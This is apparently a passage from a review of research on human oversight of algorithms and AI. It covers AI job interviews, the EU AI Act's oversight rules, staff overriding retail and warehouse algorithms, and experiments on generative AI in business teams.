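These were entry-level jobs in an industry with very high staff turnover and continuous recruitment. Recruiters could make an offer to anyone above a certain standard. Most employers have a fixed number of vacancies, so better interviews could help them only by improving whom they choose. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, also cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. The guide suited short interviews about shifts, experience and pay, and an interview for a senior post might gain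 less from consistency.

The new arrangement also shifted work rather than reducing it. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. The whole process took 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter, although this difference was only marginally significant. Recruiters may wait longer before reviewing interviews they did not conduct.

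AI interviews may not save money at Philippine wages. Jabarian and Henkel roughly estimate that a human interview there costs $2.48 and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's prices. The company had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, which it classes as high-risk. Article 14 sets out what this oversight involves, and Article 26 adds duties for the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer.

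| | What the Act expects |
|---|---|
| **The provider, which develops the AI** | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively; build in safeguards where feasible; identify any that the deployer should put in place |
| **The deployer, such as an employer** | Follow the provider's instructions; assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
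| **The person who oversees it** | Be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system |

Article 14 lists what the system must enable the person to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but strictly speaking it gives her no duties.

The Act's requirements for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly buy the EU more time.

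Article 14 covers the power to override the AI and the danger of relying on it too much, as well as the design of the AI. But it does not require anybody to show that the overseer improves decisions. The professionals in the Commission's experiment still favoured men when the AI did, even though they had much of what Article 14 describes: relevant experience, an explanation of each grade, a warning about bias and complete freedom to reject the advice.

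The rules are harder to apply to the AI interviewer, because it makes no recommendation for a recruiter to reverse. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare for an assessment, so a provider might argue that an AI that only interviews applicants is not high-risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so whether that argument holds would depend on what else the AI does with applicants' answers.

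### Green's case for institutional oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they rely on abilities people mostly lack. The policies assume that a person can tell when an algorithm is wrong and will then override it. Experiments suggest that people do this badly, and that explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help.

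Green thinks ineffective oversight can be worse than none. It reassures the public, so a government can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify. It also moves the blame for mistakes from the agency and the vendor to the employee who failed to catch them.

He proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review the justification, and the agency can go ahead only with democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone relies on the human overseer.

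The Commission's experiment supports Green's doubts, but the child-welfare hotline shows that his claim about human ability is too general. Whether oversight works seems to depend heavily on what the overseer knows, which is a reason to test it in each setting.

Others have called for tests of human oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show it fails to prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

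An employer could run its own simple test by giving recruiters past applications with a mix of sound and deliberately biased recommendations, and measuring how often they follow each kind. If they follow both equally often, their review is not protecting applicants. Green's second stage is harder to apply to a private company, which has no equivalent of democratic approval. A regulator or a works council might fill that role, but either would need access to the evidence.

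### Keeping somebody accountable

The main reply to Green is that people are needed for accountability even if they don't make decisions more accurate. *Better Together? Human Oversight as Means to Achieve Fairness in the European AI Act Governance* counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, along with equal treatment.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 1,919 people judged hiring procedures in which an AI decided alone, screened applicants first or made a suggestion to a person. People who saw a procedure as less legitimate, meaning that the employer had less right to decide that way, were more inclined to withdraw their application (a correlation of −0.46). This is only a correlation between survey answers, but it suggests that employers have a practical reason to care whether a procedure seems legitimate.

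Accountability is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not justify putting a powerless reviewer at the end of the process. A recruiter can't fairly be held accountable for an error she had no means of detecting. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides.

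Responsibility can also rest with the people who choose and design the system. WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025) reports that a panel of recruitment and computing experts agreed that AI hiring tools can reduce discrimination only if humans remain accountable for their design and implementation. This is compatible with Green's proposal, which also puts the main responsibility on the organisation.

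The Philippine arrangement makes one part of accountability easier, because a recruiter who rejects an applicant can point to the interview and the test scores and does not have to explain a model's recommendation. But if the AI never asked about the applicant's most relevant experience, the recruiter may not know that anything is missing, and the company would be accountable for the omission.

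## Store and warehouse staff who can override an algorithm

Retail chains can measure how much money an override makes or loses, which lenders and employers usually can't. They sell the same product in hundreds of stores, so they can follow an algorithm in some stores, follow their staff in others and compare the profits. When a car-parts chain did this, it found that staff overrides of its stocking tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. In a later experiment, staff changed an algorithm's input forecast instead of overriding its output, and profit rose by 4.92%.

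Much of the evidence comes from systems that predate today's language models. Zara's pricing data end in 2013, Alibaba's packing experiment ran in 2018, and the results on the stocking tool appeared in 2020. These programs forecast demand or searched for the best price or box, and staff could reject the result.

### Information, incentives and error

Suppose a program recommends that a shop stop selling a wiper blade, but the manager keeps it. She may have contextual information, such as knowing that a local taxi firm has just bought cars that use it. Her incentives may also differ from the company's. If her bonus depends on sales, stocking an extra product can raise it but not lower it, while head office pays for the unsold stock. Or she may be wrong, because she overestimates demand or sticks to an old rule of thumb.

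How a company should respond to an override depends on why the employee made it. It should keep overrides that add information the algorithm lacks. If her bonus encouraged the override, the company would have to change the bonus. If she misjudged the situation, it could show her better figures or take the decision away from her.

The average effect of overrides on profit combines the effects of useful information, differing incentives and error, so researchers need to look at where the overrides occur. If staff have useful information, their overrides should raise profit, especially where the company has little data. If their incentives differ from the company's, overrides should improve whatever the company pays or judges them on, even when profit falls. Overrides made in error should follow the person's old habits and benefit nobody.

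### Car parts flagged for removal

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants decide what the stores stock. Choosing stock is hard because a car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car won't start will not wait for a delivery. The retailer built a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each store, and flagged weak products for removal. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), merchants rejected more than half of the flags.

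For 12 months, the retailer respected these overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The overrides lost money on average, but for new products whose sales were still growing, they raised profit by more than 23%. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. The average loss is less certain than the difference between new and older products, because it was significant only at the 10% level in several statistical checks, while the difference held up in all of them.

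That difference helps to separate information from error. A new part has no sales record for an algorithm to learn from, but merchants can ask the supplier about demand, and they told the researchers that they did so all the time. Manufacturers see that demand before any retailer does, because dealers buy parts directly from them to repair cars under warranty. For an older part, the sales record probably contains most of what a supplier knows, but merchants kept many of those parts anyway.

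The experiment provides less evidence about incentives, because every override kept a product that the tool had flagged. A merchant who did this out of worry about complaints from stores would cause the same losses on old parts as one who misjudged demand.

The simplest remedy would be to allow overrides only for new products. George Mason University suggests a larger change, in which merchants choose the products and the algorithm distributes them among the stores. Merchants would then no longer review billions of possible combinations of product and store.

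### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) tested another division of work in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, again at a car parts chain. An algorithm used demand forecasts to work out how much stock to hold. Merchants could change the forecasts for some products before the algorithm used them, while the company left the other forecasts unchanged. Letting merchants make changes raised profit by an average of 4.92%.

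The experiment covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. "Higher-earning" products are the half that brought in the most gross margin the year before.

| Products | Forecast left alone | Merchants could change it |
|---|---|---|
| **New, with growing sales** | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| **Established** | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| **Higher-earning half** | 2.55 | 1.81 |
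| **Lower-earning half** | 2.18 | 2.69 |

Merchants again knew something useful about new products, and cut the error by about 60%. They made no difference to accuracy on established products as a whole. Error rose for the lower-earning half, but the increase was not significant.

Kesavan and colleagues also checked whether merchants were bringing in information or just correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Call the algorithm's error ε and the merchant's change η. The variance of the new error is

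var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

Changing a forecast adds variation (the middle term), so it reduces the total only if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, strongly enough that the covariance is below −½ var(η). In the experiment var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the total changed by 2,361 − 4,130, a reduction of about 1,770. The average change was only 0.32, so merchants were not simply shifting every forecast in one direction. This pattern fits well with merchants having private information, although a merchant who interpreted the same sales history better than the algorithm would also produce it.

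Merchants' incentives also help here, because they have more reason to think hard about products that earn a lot. About two-thirds of the total gain came from the highest-earning tenth of products, and 97% came from the top fifth. Merchants had altered the forecasts for about 80% of established products, and their changes reduced profit on some low-earning products. The chain could probably ask them to review only the top-earning 30% without losing any profit.

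This experiment partly revises the earlier result, because merchants raised profit on higher-earning established products, whereas overrides of the stocking tool had lost money on older ones. The new procedure may explain the difference, since merchants supplied what they knew about demand and left the algorithm to calculate stock. But the experiments also covered different decisions and used different methods to select products, and neither compared the two procedures directly. Comparing the procedures with the same merchants and algorithm, and changing only the point at which merchants intervene, would be a fairly pure test of process.

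### Packers who take a bigger box

At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm prescribed which items to pack, in what order and in which box, to waste as little space as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box.

They distinguish two kinds of departure from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer finds a better solution because she knows something the algorithm does not, such as that a coat will squash into a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, she can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. For example, the items may fit the prescribed box only in one awkward arrangement, so she tries for a while, gives up and fetches a larger one. Complexity deviations are errors in a broad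 sense, but much of the fault lies with instructions that are hard to follow.

Sun and colleagues trained a model on past packages to identify those that packers were likely to move to a larger box, and the revised algorithm prescribed a larger box for these packages from the start. They tested it between 27 August and 9 September 2018 on 782,360 packages and 757 workers, randomly assigning orders to the old or the new algorithm.

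For the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The time saving is more meaningful, because compliance was bound to improve somewhat once the instructions were closer to what packers were already doing.

The new algorithm probably prescribes some larger boxes unnecessarily, since packers using the old one did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) acknowledges that spending on boxes may rise but reports that fewer delays save more. Under the new algorithm, packers still switched to a larger box for almost a quarter of the targeted packages. Some may do so out of habit or caution, whatever size the algorithm prescribes.

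Alibaba changed the AI but not the packers' job, so this counts as a change to an agent feature. But the researchers could design this change only because they had studied what happened after the algorithm gave its instructions. A packing algorithm that was more accurate only in the sense of wasting less space would have made matters worse if it had prescribed tighter boxes.

### Clearance prices at Zara

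At the end of each season, the clothing retailer Zara cuts the price of leftover stock, usually in weekly steps. One manager per country makes the decisions, supported by a small committee. In 2008 Zara tested software that forecast demand and recommended prices to maximise revenue. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries, and the company extended the software to other countries from 2010.

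Managers setting Zara's clearance prices often ignored the software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed seven clearance campaigns from 2010 to 2013. In the first campaign, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores accepted 61% of the recommended prices, while managers working for franchise companies accepted 46%. When managers rejected a recommendation, they had typically cut a price that the software recommended leaving unchanged.

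Much of this happened because the managers had learned to cut the price of anything that would not sell out before the sale ended. Suppose a country has 100 coats that normally cost €50. At €40, 70 of them will sell, for €2,800. At €25, all 100 will sell, for €2,500. Under the old rule, managers would choose €25, although it brings in €300 less, because unsold coats are easier to see than lost revenue. The software's screen also resembled the old reports, which showed stock and speed of sale.

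Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers' likelihood of rejecting a recommendation rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the stock would take to sell. Different incentives are an unlikely reason, since the software maximised revenue and managers' pay rose with it. Some managers surely knew about local holidays or fashions, but that would not explain why rejections kept following the old rule. Error is therefore the best explanation. However, the study did not measure what each override cost, and the researchers concede that such records cannot prove which bias was responsible.

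With each additional price to set within a product group, managers in Zara's own countries became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, often by merging prices so that they would have fewer to decide later. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to override it, apparently leaving more of the work to the software.

Zara then changed the screen twice without changing how the software calculated prices. In summer 2011 it added the measure the software was designed to maximise, which is clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. For the coats, this is 56% at €40 and 50% at €25. Displaying it had no significant effect. In summer 2012 Zara added each manager's own figure for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' acceptance of recommendations then rose by about 9.5 percentage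 points relative to managers in Zara's own countries.

A manager who sees a figure of 56 can't tell whether it is good unless she also knows, for example, that last year's was 60. The result suggests that feedback changes behaviour only when people have something to compare it with, but Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. The managers in the comparison group had also asked for the changes and may have responded to them, in which case the true effect was larger. The least compliant quarter of franchise managers improved by 15 points and the most compliant quarter fell by 5. Some of this change would have happened anyway, because extreme figures tend to move back towards the average.

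Revenue also improved over the period, but without a control group, the screen's contribution is unknown. Even after both changes, managers accepted fewer than 70% of recommendations on average.

### Algorithm aversion and the power to adjust

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm, even one that performs better than the person would alone. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015 and later reported that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify its output, even slightly.

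An employer might accept somewhat worse decisions if staff then use the algorithm more often. Suppose each product earns €100 without the algorithm and €110 when staff follow it exactly. If they use it for only 40% of products, the average is €104. If letting staff make small changes lowers the €110 to €107 but persuades them to use the algorithm for 80% of products, the average rises to €105.60.

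Zara's experience suggests that permission to override an algorithm is not enough by itself, because people may become willing to use the tool and still overrule it most of the time. Zara's managers could change any recommended price from the beginning, and the software would recalculate the expected revenue, yet franchise managers still rejected more than half of the recommendations.

Aversion to algorithms is not universal. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research in which it was stronger for uncertain or subjective questions, and other research in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Zara's managers seem to have been more attached to their old rule than averse to algorithms in general. This matters in practice because a company can replace a rule of thumb by changing what staff see and what it praises them for.

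A low override rate can also mislead, because a manager who leaves a price alone may not have looked at it. PLUS's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* describes research by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner in which managers had trouble adjusting hotel room prices because they received so many recommendations.

### Blocking the overrides that are likely to lose money

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm set prices by default. Category managers, who specialise in products such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with lower ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue during the study period. The researchers ran two experiments in which the company blocked overrides for randomly selected products.

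| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Products** | 32,000 in 12 countries | 650,000 in 8 countries |
| **Overrides blocked** | Only some of those predicted to do badly | All of them, for the selected products |
| **Effect of blocking on profit** | Significant increase | No significant change |

In the second experiment, blocking overrides also reduced revenue, as expected if the managers' discounts sold more goods at a lower margin. The effects of overrides again varied widely around the average. Overrides raised profit when the company's own measure predicted they would do well, and managers would have lost that benefit under full automation.

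For each override, the company compares the profit margin it predicts at the manager's price with the margin it predicts at the algorithm's price. Huelden and colleagues propose using this comparison to block the worst overrides and allow the rest, which would limit managers' authority without changing the pricing algorithm.

The measure relies on the same kind of prediction that managers are supposed to correct, so a manager's well-informed discount may look like a mistake if the company's forecast has missed a new fashion. The first experiment shows that the blocked overrides lost money on average, but the filter could still block a few of the most valuable overrides.

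Zalando's managers notice trends that are hard to put into data. But each manager sets a single discount for a product across all countries, while the algorithm can choose a different one for each country. A manager who rightly sees that a jacket is going out of fashion in Germany will therefore also cut its price where it is still selling well. An average category has about 39,000 products, so she hardly has time to set discounts country by country. Telling her about the error would not help much, but a screen that let her apply a discount to selected countries might.

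All these experiments measure the value of overrides by what the company earns, which may not match what is best for customers. Pricing algorithms can raise prices across a market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants in an experiment choose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control of it. Those choices considerably weakened the algorithm's effect on market prices and in some cases reversed it.

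### Pressure, performance measures and newer evidence

Research on forecasting is similarly mixed. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when they were large. Optimism could explain this difference, and so could incentives, since someone who gets blamed for empty shelves has a reason to forecast high.

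Few field studies isolate incentives, and none of the experiments above varied them. The closest evidence comes from *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which describes research at a large retailer. Managers there improved forecasts by overriding them selectively when historical data were limited or conditions uncertain, as the car-parts merchants did. They made forecasts worse when under pressure from others in the business or when their incentives conflicted with accuracy. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers delayed recommended orders and rushed to place orders the system had not recommended. The paper suggests managers' own biases as the reason, but a manager judged on missed sales but not on storage costs might behave in much the same way.

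A study in finance had a more favourable result. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from AI alone with advice that people and AI produced together. Their findings contradicted the concern that people would override the AI inefficiently.

In July 2026 Business Insider reported a dispute about overrides at Amazon, where software recommends how many people should work in each part of a warehouse. Managers complained that the software lacked information about conditions on the floor. In one example from Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, it responded to a brief slowdown by recommending staff cuts that made no sense to the people there. But managers also added hours when they feared a shortage would hurt their own area's productivity, according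 to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

Amazon's planning documents called for its automated staffing system to enforce its recommendations. Amazon disputes the premise of Drecksler's story, *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software*, and says it is testing the tools at a few American sites to inform managers, not to replace their judgement.

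The reports contain no figures on what the overrides cost or saved. Constant overriding seems to have made the software harder to improve, since Amazon could not see how a rejected recommendation would have worked. Amazon could find out as the car-parts retailer did, by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing those shifts with ones on which managers had the final say.

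## Generative AI in business teams

A stocking or pricing program gives staff a number to accept or change. A language model can help with almost any step of office work, from the first ideas to the final memo, so employees must repeatedly decide how to divide the work with it. In experiments at large companies, using a language model has often improved people's writing, but not always their conclusions.

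The most direct test of a prescribed procedure took place at the clothing retailer Gap. Pairs who had to follow a set protocol for using AI together wrote worse plans than pairs who used the same AI however they liked, and about a quarter of the pairs following the protocol finished no plan. The experiment has serious flaws, but it gives some reason to doubt that a designed process will beat an improvised one.

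### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Good results could count towards bonuses and promotion.

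About half the consultants developed and marketed a new shoe through 18 small tasks that GPT-4 could do well. The other 373 used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed this business case so that GPT-4 would struggle without the consultant's guidance.

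| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business case: correct recommendation** | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| **Business case: time taken** | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| **Business case: graders' score for coherence** | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| **Shoe tasks: graders' score for quality (1–10)** | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

On the business case, consultants with AI were faster and wrote more coherent recommendations, but they were wrong more often. A manager who has to judge a recommendation by reading it could therefore mistake coherence for correctness.

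The guidance slightly improved performance on the shoe tasks, but the consultants who received it did worst on the business case. The gap between the two AI groups on that case is not quite significant by a rough calculation (p ≈ 0.08). If the gap is real, the guidance probably made consultants rely more on GPT-4 whether or not its answers were right, as explanations did for people judging beer reviews.

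Karim Lakhani, one of the researchers, attributed the wrong answers to user error and said such systems have no user guide, according to The Harvard Crimson (2023). The guidance was a kind of user guide, though, and it did not help here. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also ran the experiment with freelance recruiters, told the newspaper that consultants worked in two ways. "Centaurs" divided the work clearly between themselves and the AI, while "cyborgs", the majority, went back and forth with it constantly. He thought both could succeed. Because the consultants chose their own way of working, comparing the two groups would not show which way is better.

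The results are also old, because the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model might well detect the details in the interviews. Because the researchers designed the case so that the AI would fail, the average fall of 19 percentage points doesn't measure how often AI leads consultants to wrong answers in ordinary work.

Experts doing familiar work could not easily tell which tasks the AI would do badly. The paper calls the uneven boundary between the tasks AI does well and those it does badly a "jagged frontier". This is the more lasting finding, because people will still have to find the boundary after a better model moves it.

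### A colleague or an AI at Procter & Gamble

The consultants worked alone, whereas *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do some of what a colleague does. In the study, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day proposing products to meet real needs in their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one commercial and one research and development (R&D) specialist. Half of each group had generative AI. Several independent evaluators judged the proposals, and the best ones went to the leaders of the business units.

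Individuals with AI produced work of the same quality as pairs without it. The March 2025 working paper, based on 776 professionals, reported the following quality gains, in standard deviations, over a person working alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | 0 | +0.37 |
| **Two people** | +0.24 | +0.39 |

Adding a colleague therefore raised average quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI but only 0.02 with it. AI also saved individuals about 16% of their time and pairs about 13%. A pair with AI used roughly twice as much total working time as an individual with AI and produced work of almost the same average quality.

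AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from the other department would have brought. Without AI, R&D specialists tended to write technical proposals and commercial specialists commercial ones, while those who used AI wrote more balanced proposals in both groups. Participants with AI also reported more positive emotions than those working alone without it.

The gains came mainly from better initial ideas rather than better selection among them. This suggests dividing the work so that the AI helps produce options and people choose among them, but nobody in the experiment was assigned to work that way.

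The experiment also cannot show that AI improves the company's product decisions, because it measured only evaluators' opinions of proposals written in a day. A company deciding whether to launch a product also needs to know whether it can make the product at a reasonable cost and whether customers will buy it. Some of the best ideas were good enough to enter the company's development process, but they were still far from being successful products.

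The pairs were also formed only for this task. A company that replaced colleagues with AI on this evidence could lose benefits that a one-day experiment does not measure, such as what commercial and technical staff learn from each other over the years. The AI was older than the publication date suggests. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a One Useful Thing post by one of the researchers, says the experiment took place the summer before the working paper, which was in 2024.

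### Groups that fail to pool what they know

Each Procter & Gamble pair had two kinds of expertise, but groups often make poor use of what their members know. Suppose three managers are choosing a supplier. All three know the same four advantages of supplier A. Supplier B has six, but each manager knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each manager initially prefers A, by four advantages to two. If they pooled their information, they would choose B, by six to four.

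Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups often choose wrongly in such cases because members negotiate over their initial preferences, discuss mostly what everyone already knows, and rely on facts that someone else can confirm.

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave a hidden-profile task to 215 people in 81 teams. Some teams had no AI, some had a ChatGPT-based assistant that held all the relevant facts, and the rest had one that held only some of them, much like a human member.

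| | AI with all the facts | AI with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing of information** | Much less lopsided than in teams without AI | Somewhat less lopsided |
| **Attitude to the AI** | Trust, with balanced attention to what it contributed | Mistrust and a critical focus on it |
| **Decisions** | More accurate than teams without AI | No better than teams without AI |

The two assistants had different information, which is both a property of the AI and part of the collaboration process. In the supplier example, an AI that has all ten facts can list them. An AI that has only the four facts about A and two about B would confirm the managers' mistake. The managers would be right to question it, but doing so would not reveal the four missing facts.

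The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement required an AI, because no team received a complete list of the facts on paper. Such a list might have worked as well. In a company, some important facts are probably not in any file, so an AI with access to every document may still resemble the assistant that had only some of the facts, and a team may not know which kind it has.

Zercher and colleagues based their explanations on surveys, videos of the discussions and chat logs, and described the experiment as exploratory. With about 27 teams in each condition, the finding that information matters is better supported than the explanation of how trust and discussion produced the result.

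### A required protocol at Gap

Unlike these experiments, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) required some participants to follow a set procedure for working with the AI. The experiment took place at Gap, with 388 employees who had signed up for a day of AI training. The researchers grouped them into 194 pairs, matching partners as far as possible on department, seniority and comfort with AI, and randomly assigned half the pairs to a protocol called "Create-Out-Loud".

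Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. To prevent vague answers, every item had to include a number or name something specific, such as a system or a dataset. All the pairs had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The control pairs could use it however they liked, together or separately. The others had to follow three steps:

1. Meet on Microsoft Teams.
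2. Talk through the plan aloud, which produced a transcript.
3. Ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

GPT-4o-mini, an AI model, graded each plan out of 22 for the opportunities and risks it identified, the quality of its proposed actions, and its strategic insight.

| | Free use of Copilot | Required protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs assigned** | 97 | 97 |
| **Pairs that produced a plan** | 93 | 71 |
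| **Average score of those plans** | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| **Average length** | 740 words | 454 words |

The difference in scores is large, about 0.8 standard deviations. If a missing plan counts as zero, the averages for all assigned pairs are 15.0 and 7.8. Pairs using the protocol also scored lower on each of the four parts of the grade.

Just after the task, the two groups gave similar ratings for how productive and smooth the work had been (3.4 out of 5 with free use, 3.5 with the protocol). A company that evaluated the protocol with a feedback form would probably have missed the problem.

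### How far the result can be trusted

The most serious flaw is that all the control pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon, so any other difference between the sessions could have affected the result. Farach and colleagues point out that the time of day typically changes mental performance by at most 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, much less than the gap they found. But this doesn't rule out practical problems such as a slow network or tired organisers. A network fault would have been particularly misleading, because only the protocol pairs had to hold a video call.

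The missing plans also make the scores hard to compare, since pairs that finished despite the protocol may not be typical. To test how much this could matter, the researchers discarded 23.7% of the control group's plans, so that both groups had the same proportion left. The protocol's disadvantage grew to 7.0 points when they discarded the worst plans, and shrank to 3.3 points but remained significant when they discarded the best. Missing plans are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, assuming the protocol did not enable any pairs to finish that would otherwise have failed.

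Another problem is that the AI grader gave longer plans higher scores. Adjusting for length also reduces the difference to 3.3 points. This adjustment could overcorrect, because pairs that run out of time write less, and that is part of the harm. But the task asked for a single page, so giving higher scores to 740-word plans may reward pairs for ignoring the instructions.

Human graders scored a sample of the plans without knowing which group had written them. They gave lower scores than the AI did but ranked the plans similarly (a correlation of 0.79), and the plans written under the protocol still scored worse. The graders agreed only modestly with each other, which suggests that the grading scheme was unclear.

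Farach and colleagues did not preregister the study, but they list which analyses they planned in advance. They chose the checks for missing plans, length and time of day only after seeing the data. They all work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot and Teams, but both groups had the same access to Copilot, and a poor result for a procedure built on Microsoft's products does not obviously promote them. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the analysis.

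On balance, the protocol probably did harm on the day, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

### Why the protocol may have failed

Only 37 of the 165 participants whose answers the researchers could classify followed the protocol. Another 77 could not meet their partner online, and 51 met but did not use Copilot together. The table gives average scores, adjusted for other differences, for pairs that produced a plan and reported how they had worked.

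| | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Control group** | 84 | 17.2 |
| **Met and used Copilot together** | 22 | 12.5 |
| **Could not meet** | 23 | 12.3 |
| **Met but used Copilot separately** | 17 | 9.8 |

Farach and colleagues take the spread among the protocol pairs as a sign that the protocol itself contributed to the result. However, pairs that could not meet scored as badly as pairs that completed all three steps, even though they had no joint conversation for Copilot to draft from. Lost time would explain this, since both groups had less than half an hour left for writing, but so would a problem with the afternoon session. The groups are small and nobody assigned pairs to them, so this is only a hint.

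Protocol pairs had to talk before they could write, even if they connected at once, whereas control pairs could start writing immediately. Among control pairs, 69% reached 70% of the available marks, compared with 34% of protocol pairs.

In the drafting step, Copilot worked from a conversation and, as Farach and colleagues note, lacked the employees' knowledge of the company. When a plan had to name real systems and figures, Copilot could include them only if somebody had mentioned them aloud.

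The pairs may also have had little to gain from talking. Farach and colleagues expect such a protocol to help when partners know different things, the technology works and the task needs several perspectives. But they paired people from the same department, who probably knew much the same things. The Procter & Gamble pairs combined people from different departments, and Zercher and colleagues gave team members different facts. Create-Out-Loud might work better with partners like those.

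Participants in the Gap experiment tried an unfamiliar procedure only once, whereas radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial may have got better at working with the AI as the trial went on. The Gap experiment therefore measured the initial drawbacks of using a protocol, and can't show whether practice would have made it worthwhile.

### Training people to treat AI as a thought partner

For the second task, each group had its own session, and participants worked alone on a response to three concerns about AI at Gap: data privacy, job losses and energy use. Before this task, the control group received ordinary training in Copilot's features and prompt writing. The group that had followed the protocol instead received "partnership training", which encouraged participants to stop using AI like a search engine and treat it as a thought partner or a smart intern. They practised giving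 it context, asking follow-up questions and correcting its course.

The average score was 18.1 out of 20 after partnership training and 17.3 after ordinary training, which is not a significant difference. The task was too easy for scores to separate the documents well, since 68% of them received full marks. The share of documents with full marks was higher after partnership training (77%) than after ordinary training (62%, p = 0.022).

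That result is weak, because the researchers chose this measure after seeing how many documents had full marks, and many people submitted nothing.

| | Ordinary training | Partnership training |
|---|---|---|
| **People assigned** | 194 | 194 |
| **Documents submitted** | 123 | 87 |
| **Documents with full marks** | 76 | 67 |
| **Full marks as a share of documents** | 62% | 77% |
| **Full marks as a share of people assigned** | 39% | 35% |

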